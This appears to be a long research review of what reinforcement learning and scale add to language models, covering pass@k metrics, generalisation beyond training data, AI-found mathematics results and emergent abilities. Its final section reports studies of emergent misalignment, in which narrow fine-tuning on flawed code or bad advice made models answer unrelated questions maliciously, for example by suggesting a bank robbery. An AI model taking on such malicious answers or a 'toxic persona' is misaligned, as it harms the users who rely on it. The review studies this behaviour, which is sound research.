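All three models performed F and G almost perfectly after learning each separately, but two of the models never learned to combine the two through GRPO. When first given 100 worked examples of combinations, each model solved some new problems, and GRPO then improved its performance considerably.

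Gemma-3-1B seems to be an exception, because it improved from a score of zero on the test problems. Qu found in the training logs that the model had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once when given 64 attempts at each. That is at least six successes in 128,000 attempts, or roughly one in 20,000, which was apparently enough to start the improvement. The test score alone would not have shown this ability.

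Qu argues that researchers should take two measurements before training. One is support for the whole solution, meaning how often the model solves the complete problem within a feasible number of attempts. The other is mastery of the component skills, measured by the model's success rate on the weakest skill when someone tests each skill separately. The combinations give three regimes:

| Regime | Whole solutions | Component skills | Expected effect of RLVR |
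|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Common enough to sample | Mastered | Existing solutions become more frequent |
| Composition-limited | Very rare or not observed | Mastered | The model can learn the combination if some attempts succeed |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare or not observed | At least one missing | Little improvement until other training supplies the skill |

If a model solves complete problems but fails tests of their supposed components, Qu treats the tests as suspect, since the model may have used another method. The regimes have no sharp boundaries because both measurements are continuous and depend on the number of attempts.

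This account explains how Yue and colleagues could find sharpening on familiar mathematics while Yuan and colleagues found new combinations. However, the experiment gives better evidence for measuring whole-solution support than for measuring component mastery. GRPO improved all the models that had learned F and then 300 combinations, even though they still scored close to zero on separate tests of G. Qu acknowledges that component mastery has not yet been shown to predict anything that whole-solution support doesn't. The three models also each have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and few real problems divide into two known operations.

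### Problems just beyond the model's reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled pretraining in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each needing two to ten arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO with problems of different lengths and tested the models on problems needing up to 20 operations. An answer counted only if every reasoning step and the final result were correct.

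Every version of GRPO raised pass@1 on problems of two to ten operations, but none raised pass@128, which had little room to improve because the base model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts. On longer problems, training on those with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, consistently raised pass@128, by as much as 42 percentage points. Training only on problems the base model had already mastered, or on problems of 17 to 20 operations, worked less well.

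Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLVR adds ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are at the model's "edge of competence", difficult but not out of reach. This also explains why researchers reach different results. Common mathematics benchmarks resemble a great deal of pretraining text, so researchers who test on them will mostly find sharpening.

They found a similar threshold for unfamiliar settings. One group of problems used the same arithmetic in a different kind of story, and pretraining included only the simplest examples of it. When those examples made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, training with GRPO didn't extend the skill to harder problems in that setting. At 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 operations. A little exposure in pretraining therefore made GRPO much more effective, even though none of the examples had solutions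 that long.

Repeated sharpening can expand what a model can do. Suppose a problem requires five steps, and a model gets each step right only 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a correct solution to learn from. If training starts with problems that need only the first step, the model succeeds about once in a hundred attempts and can learn that step. It then solves two-step problems about 1% of the time, and so on. Each stage only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, yet the final model can solve a problem that would have taken the base model about ten billion attempts. Real skills don't separate into steps this neatly, but Zhang and colleagues recommend the same procedure of measuring the model again as it improves and moving to harder problems.

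In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) found a related pattern without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning models on verified answers to logic questions. With a small training budget, it helped to choose questions that a model got wrong with greedy decoding but right in one of eight samples. Training on questions the model had failed every time, with their correct answers, lowered its accuracy.

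*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers another explanation, based on the length of training. It argues that early training exploits solutions the model already finds, which can narrow its coverage, while longer training encourages exploration and can expand it. The slow gain that Du and colleagues observed fits this account, but across the checkpoints that Wu and colleagues tested, coverage on AIME 2025 and Minerva rose partway through training and then ended below its starting level. Longer training doesn't reliably expand what a model solves, and the choice of problems probably matters at least as much.

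### What pass@k can show

When k is large, a model can score well on pass@k by guessing correctly by chance rather than through ability. Dragoi and colleagues tested the base model on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, and it solved all of them within 8,192 attempts. Choosing among those 30 answers at random would solve 99.98% of the problems within 256 attempts.

AIME has the same weakness at higher values of k. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 99.97% within 8,192. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 within 8,192 attempts, while ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 83.3%. They also found that some trained models give a narrower range of final answers. A model that tries fewer different answers will guess correctly by luck less often, so some of this gap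 may not reflect lost ability.

Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, because Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in code generation, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. They also checked solutions by hand and found that base models can solve some hard problems by sound reasoning, although they checked few problems.

Dragoi and colleagues propose replacing a large k with a minimum success rate. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. If G(τ) is this share, then

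pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ that gives more weight to small values of τ as k grows. At k = 256, about 92% of the weight is on success rates (τ) below 1%. Which of two models ranks higher can therefore depend on how reliable they need to be.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of mathematics problem and tested it on variations it had not practised. The table compares it before training, after GRPO, and after a version of reinforcement learning designed to preserve exploration:

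| Minimum success rate | Before training | GRPO | Exploration-preserving version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.9% | 22.7% | 33.6% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 12.0% | 23.3% |

A user who gets one answer and can't check it will care most about these figures. For someone with an automatic checker and plenty of computing time, a success rate of one in a thousand may be enough. Cover@τ would not show that ability at either rate in the table, so it complements pass@k but can't replace it.

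Neither measure can show that a model's success probability is exactly zero. After 256 failures in a row, the upper limit at 95% confidence is still about 1.2%, and after 8,192 it is about 0.037%.

Suppose RLVR raises the probability of solving a problem on one attempt from 0.1% to 5%. With 256 attempts, the model has only a 23% chance of solving it before training but is practically certain to after training, so the result would usually count as an expansion. With 8,192 attempts, the model would almost certainly succeed both before and after training, and the same change would look like sharpening. The 226 newly solved problems in the curriculum experiment could include many such cases. A claim that training added an ability therefore needs a stated number of attempts, just as the practical reading does.

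### From small open models to frontier systems

The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and several have fewer than 2 billion. Some of the training was also limited. Qu used only 150 updates. Yue and colleagues used only 2,000 training problems in their controlled comparison of algorithms, and they left open whether much more RLVR would let a trained model overtake its base model. Frontier developers use far more reinforcement learning, so the number of problems gained or lost in these studies is a poor guide to the effects of frontier training.

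Whatever the model's size, a group of attempts that all fail gives GRPO no reward signal, and a finite number of failures never proves that success is impossible. But a strong base model will occasionally succeed on harder problems, which gives training more to reinforce, and a developer with more computing power can sample more attempts and find rarer successes. Both make it more plausible that training on increasingly difficult problems in sequence adds abilities to frontier models, but they don't show that it does.

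Another difference is that most of these experiments had the model work alone on a fixed question, while an agent trained with tools can run a program, read the error and try again. Yue and colleagues suggest that current RLVR may fail to produce new reasoning partly because it lacks such interaction over many turns. If so, their results may underestimate what reinforcement learning can add to an agent.

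A direct test would give a frontier system and its base model the same tools and the same problems, with answers that can't be guessed. Developers of closed models rarely release the base model, so outside researchers usually can't run this test. Even with access, it would take a lot of compute. If the base model solves a problem with probability 10⁻⁵ per attempt, a 95% chance of seeing one success takes about 300,000 attempts. At 50,000 tokens per attempt, that is 15 billion tokens for one problem and 1.5 trillion for a hundred, about as much text as a small pretraining run uses.

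## Generalisation beyond the training data

Whether a language model fails on a task outside its training data depends on what is new about the task. The same model can handle one kind of novelty easily and another badly.

### Four kinds of novelty

Addition provides an example of each kind:

| What is new | Example | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| The string | A sum of two twelve-digit numbers that nobody has written down | Applying a practised procedure to new digits |
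| The combination of skills | Adding two Roman numerals and giving the answer in Welsh | Using skills together that the training text used separately |
| The length or difficulty | Adding two 500-digit numbers after practice on at most 20 digits | Repeating the same steps many more times without a slip |
| The concept or method | Inventing place value when every example uses tally marks | Finding a procedure that no example contains |

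New strings are very weak evidence that a model generalises beyond its training data. There are far more sensible hundred-token passages than any training set could hold, so almost any passage of that length a model writes is new unless it is quoting.

New combinations of skills are stronger evidence of generalisation, because training can't cover them all. A thousand skills form about 41 billion groups of four. A separate 500-token example of each group would take about 20 trillion tokens, as many as a large pretraining run uses. A model that could handle any group of four would have to combine skills that never appeared together in its training data.

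Longer cases mostly test reliability, since a small chance of error at each step adds up over many steps. New concepts are the hardest to identify, because people disagree about when a clever use of old ideas counts as a new concept.

Researchers call a task "out of distribution" when it differs from the training data, but whether it differs depends on which feature they compare. Let φ(x) be that feature of a task x, such as its length or subject. Then x is out of distribution with respect to φ if almost no training examples have the same value of φ. Most long prompts are out of distribution if φ(x) is their exact wording, but hardly any are if φ(x) is the language they are written in.

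Researchers should choose φ before running the test, because once they know the result, they can always find some way in which a failed task was unusual or a solved task was familiar.

### The Novelty Horizon

One version of the content reading uses geometry to state the respect. It holds that models can only interpolate within the convex hull of their training data. If the training examples are points x₁, …, x_N, their convex hull contains every weighted average

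λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N

where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1. For two numbers, the hull is everything between them. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the usual intuition, which is that predicting a value inside the hull probably takes interpolation, while predicting one outside it takes extrapolation.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, build a general limit on LLMs from this idea. They place a task beyond a model's "Novelty Horizon", where the model cannot perform it reliably, if at least one of three conditions holds:

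1. The task requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data.
2. It requires causal reasoning that the correlations learned in training don't encode.
3. It concerns events, theories or data that first became available after the training data ended.

They argue that larger models, more data and better prompts cannot take an LLM past this horizon.

To test the idea, they asked GPT-5.2 to write programs that would generate data for a short circuit. The real circuit had three diodes that limited the voltage, and a sensor that measured the current. One prompt gave only the nominal voltages and currents, and another added the experimental procedure. The table compares the generated data with real measurements at the 2.5-volt setting:

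| Quantity | Nominal values only | With the procedure | Real measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average voltage | 2.501 V | 0.054 V | 0.913 V |
| Average current | 50.0 A | 4.9 A | 8.5 A |
| Excess kurtosis of the current | About 0 | 65.4 | 0.6 |
| Correlation between successive voltages | 0.05 | Near 0 | 0.47 |

Kimuya and colleagues asked a model to write a program that generated voltage and current data. The data was clearly unrealistic. The values were wrong, and the noise lacked the slow drift of a real sensor. When they asked the model to output the numbers directly, the data had similar faults, some of them worse.

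They give most weight to a different measurement, the gap between the recorded resistance and voltage divided by current. The typical gap was 5.78 × 10⁻³ ohms in the real data and 5.31 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data. They read the tiny gap as proof that the model had not produced voltage and current as independent noisy measurements. But their prompts told the model to compute the resistance, so the result shows that the program generating the data followed its instructions. A program that calculates resistance by dividing voltage by current leaves no gap except rounding error, however noisy the two inputs are. The paper's appendix describes such a program, which adds independent noise to voltage and current before dividing.

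Another test fitted an equation for the circuit to each dataset. The equation fitted the generated data badly, but its R² on the real data was also slightly negative (−0.063 and −0.027), so it predicted the real voltages slightly worse than their mean would. The combined realism score is no more informative, because the abstract reports it as zero and the results section reports it as undefined.

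Even without flaws, the experiment would support a much narrower conclusion. The real voltage settled at 0.913 V because of the particular wires, contacts and diodes on one laboratory bench. The model would have to get that figure from outside, as it would the result of the unknown coin toss. An engineer inventing the readings from the same prompt would also be guessing, though the engineer might produce more convincing noise. The study doesn't compare the model with an engineer, and it tests only one model. Faking measurements is also a strange test of discovery, since a scientist with a new circuit would measure it, and an agent with a sensor could do the same.

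The theory is also hard to test. Kimuya and colleagues argue that the circuit lies outside the hull because no mixture of examples about resistors, diodes and noise would reproduce it, but they don't compute a hull. They also say that anyone who claims a future LLM has crossed the horizon must show that its design has changed fundamentally, and that better benchmark scores on tasks inside the hull aren't enough. If a success can always count as evidence that the task was inside, no result could refute the theory. In their conclusion, however, they limit the finding to tasks that meet the conditions and avoid claiming that LLMs can never generate new data.

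### Why the convex hull is the wrong boundary

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that when data has many dimensions, almost every new case lies outside the convex hull of the training data. A point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in at least one direction, and a space with many dimensions has a great many directions. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is also near its surface. In 1,000 dimensions, only about 0.004% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of the volume of a ball of radius 1 is more than 0.01 from the surface.

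They cite a theorem about N points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of the others approaches 1 if

N > 2^(d/2) / d

and approaches 0 if N is smaller. For d = 100 the threshold is about 10¹³ points. For d = 4,096, the size of the vectors in some LLMs, it is about 10⁶¹³. No training set will ever be that large.

Real data doesn't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard collections of images. They passed the images through a trained network that represents each one by 512 numbers, picked some of those numbers at random, and checked what share of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

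| Image collection | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With all 512 numbers, practically every test image would be outside the hull, yet networks of this kind classify most such images correctly. If models could work only inside the hull, they would fail on nearly every new photograph. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also argues that generalising in many dimensions requires extrapolation, even when test cases come from exactly the same distribution as the training cases.

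The one exception is data that lies in a flat subspace with few dimensions, where only the dimensions of that subspace count. A curved surface doesn't help, even if a single number can locate each point on it, because its hull can extend through all the surrounding dimensions.

A model can fail even on inputs inside the convex hull of its training data. For example, a model that learned that 89 and 97 are prime and only interpolated between them would call 91 prime, although it is 7 × 13.

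"Interpolation" can also be used loosely to mean staying close to familiar patterns. That may describe many models fairly, but the boundary is then no longer the convex hull of the training data, and anyone using the word this way has to state which patterns count and how close is close enough. Balestriero and colleagues show that being outside the hull tells us very little about whether a model will succeed, though they don't show that models succeed everywhere outside it. Only experiments that vary one stated feature at a time can therefore find the limits.

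### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In one such experiment, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (*Reasoning or Reciting?*, 2023) kept the procedures of eleven tasks, including addition, programming, chess and drawing, but changed a rule in each. For example, anyone who understands carrying in base 10 already knows the method for adding in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and the carry comes at nine. To add 27 and 62, one adds 7 and 2 to get nine, writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again, so the answer is 100.

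GPT-4 was the strongest model in the study. The table shows its accuracy on two-digit sums:

| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Told to think step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Step by step, with 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 probably did not simply misunderstand the request. In a separate check, Wu and colleagues asked it for the next whole number after a given one in base 9, and it was right 90% of the time.

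GPT-4 did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. A base's frequency in text therefore seems to have mattered more than its similarity to base 10. The gap between base 10 and the other bases also grew as the numbers got longer. On four-digit sums with step-by-step prompting, accuracy was 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. In chess, Wu and colleagues swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether an opening was legal. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

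This is good evidence that GPT-4's skill at addition was partly specific to base 10, but it doesn't show that the model was only reciting. Sixteen examples raised accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, though they could not have contained the answers to the thousand test sums. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They add that some altered tasks may be inherently harder, which would exaggerate the gap, and that text about the altered versions probably exists online, which would hide some of it.

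The 2023 version of GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models have far less trouble with simple changes. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) altered facts in databases and asked the same questions before and after. GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy when it only had to look up an altered fact, but it lost 10.13 percentage points on questions that required combining tables and 18.92 on those that needed longer reasoning. The model evidently could use the altered facts, but it reverted to familiar ones more often as the questions got harder.

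*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found a similar divide between two kinds of question about computer programs. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input. Someone told that the number is 7 can easily work out what the program returns for an input of 5. The question is harder for someone told only that an input of 3 returned 10, because they must first infer the 7. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on coding questions that required no such inference, but scored less than half on those that did.

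*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes fine-tuned models that applied a memorised rule even when the premise had changed. *The Illusion of What If* (August 2026) reported that six frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were still far from perfect at tracing the consequences of open-ended "what if" scenarios. They did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms determine what follows.

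None of these repeats the base-9 test, so they can't show how much of the original gap remains, but they do suggest that the same weakness now appears in longer and less structured tasks. Tools can remove the weakness in simple cases. An agent that can run Python can use it to convert both numbers from base 9, add them and convert the answer back, so a tendency to carry at ten doesn't affect the result.

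### Chains of thought on unfamiliar problems

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues asked whether those steps reflect a general procedure or imitate the training examples. To control the training data completely, they trained small models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation moved every letter a fixed distance along the alphabet, so a distance of 13 turned APPLE into NCCYR. Another rotated the letters within the string, so a shift of one place turned APPLE into PPLEA. The models had to write the intermediate string as well as the final one.

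The models were essentially perfect on combinations in their training data, but the share of completely correct answers fell to almost zero on new combinations. Models trained on strings of one length also failed on slightly shorter and longer ones. The steps often looked plausible even when they were wrong. A small amount of further training on the new kind of problem restored accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows that fluent reasoning steps are poor evidence that a model has learned a general method. It doesn't establish their broader claim that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution, because their models were trained on only a few operations, often on strings of a single length. Nothing in that training rewarded a method that would work at other lengths over one that worked only at the trained length. An LLM is trained on text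 in which procedures appear in many forms and sizes, which favours learning the general version, though the LLM may still fail to learn it. In the experiments that used reinforcement learning to teach models to combine two operations, models sometimes made no progress without a few examples of the combination but achieved near-perfect scores with them.

A model's success remains an example of what training can produce even after the model is obsolete, but its failures may disappear in newer models.

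### Inferring a fact that no document states

Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested in 2024 whether a model can learn a fact that can be inferred from many training documents together but is not stated in any of them. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between known cities and one identified only by a code such as "City 50337". No document named that city or its country. They then asked the models questions about the city without including any of the distances in the prompt.

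The distances are enough to identify the city. Suppose it is 1,050 km from Madrid, 1,100 km from Rome and 880 km from Berlin. The first distance puts it on a circle around Madrid, and the second puts it on a circle around Rome that crosses the first at two points. Only one of those points, Paris, is 880 km from Berlin. The models could often name the city and answer further questions about it, such as which country it was in.

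Treutlein and colleagues found similar abilities in other domains. After training on the results of individual coin tosses, a model could state whether the coin was biased. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown function, it could write down the function's definition or work backwards from an output to an input. They also found that the ability was unreliable, especially for the smaller model and for complicated structures.

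This result counts against the content reading if "content" means stated facts, because no document stated that City 50337 is Paris. The distances and the positions of the known cities did logically imply it, just as two factors determine their product, so a defender could answer that the documents contained the fact in that sense. But the model still had to combine many documents to obtain it, and a person who read only one of them would have learned almost nothing about which city it was.

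The experiment also suggests that deleting every copy of a sensitive statement from the training data may not stop a model from inferring it if the remaining documents jointly imply it.

### Playing better than the teachers

A model trained to imitate people can outperform them. In the 2024 paper *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained chess models only on the moves of human games, with no information about which moves were good and no practice games. One model learned from players rated at most 1,000, a beginner's level, and another from players rated at most 1,300. When the researchers sampled moves at a temperature close to zero, both models played at a rating of about 1,500.

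The explanation is that weak players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the others divide equally among three bad ones. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each bad move 0.2. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results:

| Temperature | Chance of the best move |
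|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% |

At a low temperature, the model in effect plays the most common choice among all the players it learned from. No single player makes that choice on every move, so the model can play better than each of them over a whole game.

The method fails when players make the same mistake. If 40% find the best move and the other 60% all choose the same bad one, at T = 0.1 the model plays the best move less than 2% of the time. Stronger players make fewer and more similar errors, which may explain why a third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not clearly exceed that level.

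On this account, many players would have chosen each of the model's moves. The games were new, and better than those in the training data, but the model needed no new idea about chess to produce them. Output can therefore be better than the training examples even when each part of it is familiar, as long as something selects the better parts. Here, the decoder's temperature setting made that selection.

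### New results in mathematics

Novelty is easier to judge in research mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not and specialists know which questions were open. The number of attempts the model made and what people contributed still matter.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth's early 2026 note *Claude's Cycles* describes a problem he had been working on for several weeks. Take all points (i, j, k) whose coordinates run from 0 to m − 1. Three arrows leave each point, each adding 1 to a different coordinate, with m − 1 going back to 0. The task is to divide all the arrows into three closed routes that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth had solved the case m = 3, which has 27 points and 81 arrows, and his colleague Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m from 4 to 16, but they had no general rule.

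Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote and ran programs to explore it. After about an hour, on its 31st exploration, it found a rule that works for every odd m. To follow one of the three routes, let s be the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m:

- If s = 0, add 1 to i when j = m − 1, and otherwise to k.
- If s = m − 1, add 1 to j when i is above 0, and otherwise to k.
- For any other s, add 1 to k when i = m − 1, and otherwise to j.

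For m = 3, one route starts at 000, goes to 001, 011 and then 012, and returns to 000 after visiting all 27 points. Two similar rules give the other routes.

Stappers checked the construction by computer for odd sizes up to 101, and Knuth then proved that it always works. The model came up with the rule, but people supplied the question, the small solutions that suggested a general rule might exist, and the proof. Stappers also told the model to record its progress after every program, and had to restart it when it stopped on errors. Later explorations among the 31 built on what earlier ones had found, so the formula for pass@k, which assumes independent attempts, doesn't apply to them. The model did not find a rule for even sizes in that session.

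This is a problem for the Novelty Horizon. The general rule first became available after the model's training data ended, so the third condition, taken literally, implies that the model cannot do the task reliably. One could narrow the condition to information that nobody could work out from what was already known, such as the result of a future coin toss. That version is plausible, but it no longer excludes a new theorem.

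An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Three points can form three such pairs, as an equilateral triangle, and four points can form at most five. Erdős showed in 1946 that on a suitably scaled grid, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

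Disproving this requires a fixed ε > 0 for which arbitrarily large arrangements of n points reach n^(1+ε) pairs. Drawing examples would hardly help, because with ε = 0.01, for instance, the extra factor n^0.01 is only about 1.3 for a trillion points. The disproof therefore needed a general argument, and no source could have contained a complete one while the question was open.

People supplied the conjecture and decades of related mathematics. The model may have needed several runs, as Carchidi supposes. That would mean it does such work less reliably, but it would not change whether the argument is valid or new.

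OpenAI published a much larger set of results on 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The set contains 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and OpenAI warns that those without Lean proofs could contain errors.

A Lean proof is strong evidence that a conclusion follows from its premises. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians had in mind, whether someone had already proved it, or whether it is interesting. Specialists have to judge those things, which will take time for hundreds of papers. Calculating a success rate requires knowing how many problems the model attempted without producing a result, as well as the number of manuscripts. Finding out how many of the proofs combine known techniques and how many introduce a new one requires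 comparing each proof with the existing literature, step by step.

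## Emergent behaviour in models and groups of agents

Researchers often call behaviour that nobody planned "emergent". They use the word for abilities that appear as models grow, broad changes in behaviour after narrow training, and patterns that form when agents interact. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), some studies call an ability emergent simply because developers did not explicitly train the model for it. A surprising output may mean only that people misjudged where an agent's bound lay, even though emergence seems to count against any claim that the agent is bounded.

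### Abilities that appear with scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, and say that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion. In LaMDA, another family of models, the rise came at 68 billion parameters.

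People can mistake a limit on models up to a certain size for a limit on the whole type of model. One example comes from Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the network's design or its training objective might be responsible. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat guessing without the design changes they had proposed.

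Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that many sudden jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model's loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows, following (N/c)^α with c positive and α negative. The probability of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which also rises smoothly. If an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, and errors are independent, the model succeeds with a probability of about pᴸ. The same formula applies to a task with ten steps:

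| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily, but a score that gives credit only when every step is right makes the ability seem to appear suddenly. A short test exaggerates the effect. On a 100-question test, a model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly has about a 90% chance of scoring zero.

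Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in scores even when the answer is a single token. If a model's probability for the correct one of two options rises from 0.40 to 0.49 and then to 0.51, its grade stays at 0 and then jumps to 1. The squared gap between that probability and 1, a version of the Brier score, falls gradually from 0.36 to 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. With a larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing measure. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared on two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They concluded that some claimed emergent abilities are probably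 artefacts, but not that LLMs can never have them.

Even if the chance of getting each step right improves smoothly, a model can still go from almost useless to useful for someone who needs all ten steps right. The objection is mainly about whether such jumps can be predicted. Researchers who measure the chance per step in small models can often foresee a jump that they would miss from the final scores alone.

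Later studies found jumps that remain when performance is scored on a continuous measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout pretraining on two large sets of exam questions. The models began to improve only after their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when scored by the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained on addition from different random seeds. On a continuous measure, the models still fell into separate clusters of better and worse performers, so chance can affect whether a model of a given size acquires an ability. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time.

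Loss doesn't fully predict what a model can do either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The objection about scoring explains many of the early examples, especially those with long exact answers, but not every sudden gain.

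On either view, no model exceeded a bound that applied to it. A larger model has different weights, so a smaller model's failures never limited what the larger one could output. The smaller model may also have been capable of the task. If it has a 0.001 probability of completing all ten steps, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

### Broad effects of narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers named this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of their work in 2026. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

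In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, models trained on secure code did not become malicious. When the researchers kept the flawed code but had the user request it as teaching material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, and they did so in every field. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

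Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. In that experiment, another model scored the answers and gave higher rewards to incorrect ones. The trained model was given no bad answers to copy, only a score for each answer it wrote, and it still became malicious on unrelated questions. This suggests that the training drew on something the model had already learned.

#### What fine-tuning might be changing

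One explanation is that a model learns from its training examples what kind of author to imitate. Suppose a helpful programmer leaves a flaw in 5% of answers and a malicious one in 50%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the author is malicious rather than helpful by ten. If the user asked for flawed code, both programmers would provide it, so the flaw wouldn't help identify the author. Training doesn't literally do this calculation, but the comparison explains why the wording of the request matters so much.

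Wang and colleagues found support for this account inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal vectors into about two million simpler features. One feature, which they labelled a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers.

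*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by intervening during training. The study identified a small set of directions that were present in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, and then tested what happened when it removed or added them:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning with no intervention | 27.7% |
| Removing the directions from the internal vectors during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
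| Removing the directions from the weight updates instead | 26.6% |
| Adding the directions to a model without harmful fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% |

A different explanation is that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. This can't be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues got a similar effect from supervised fine-tuning of a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct.

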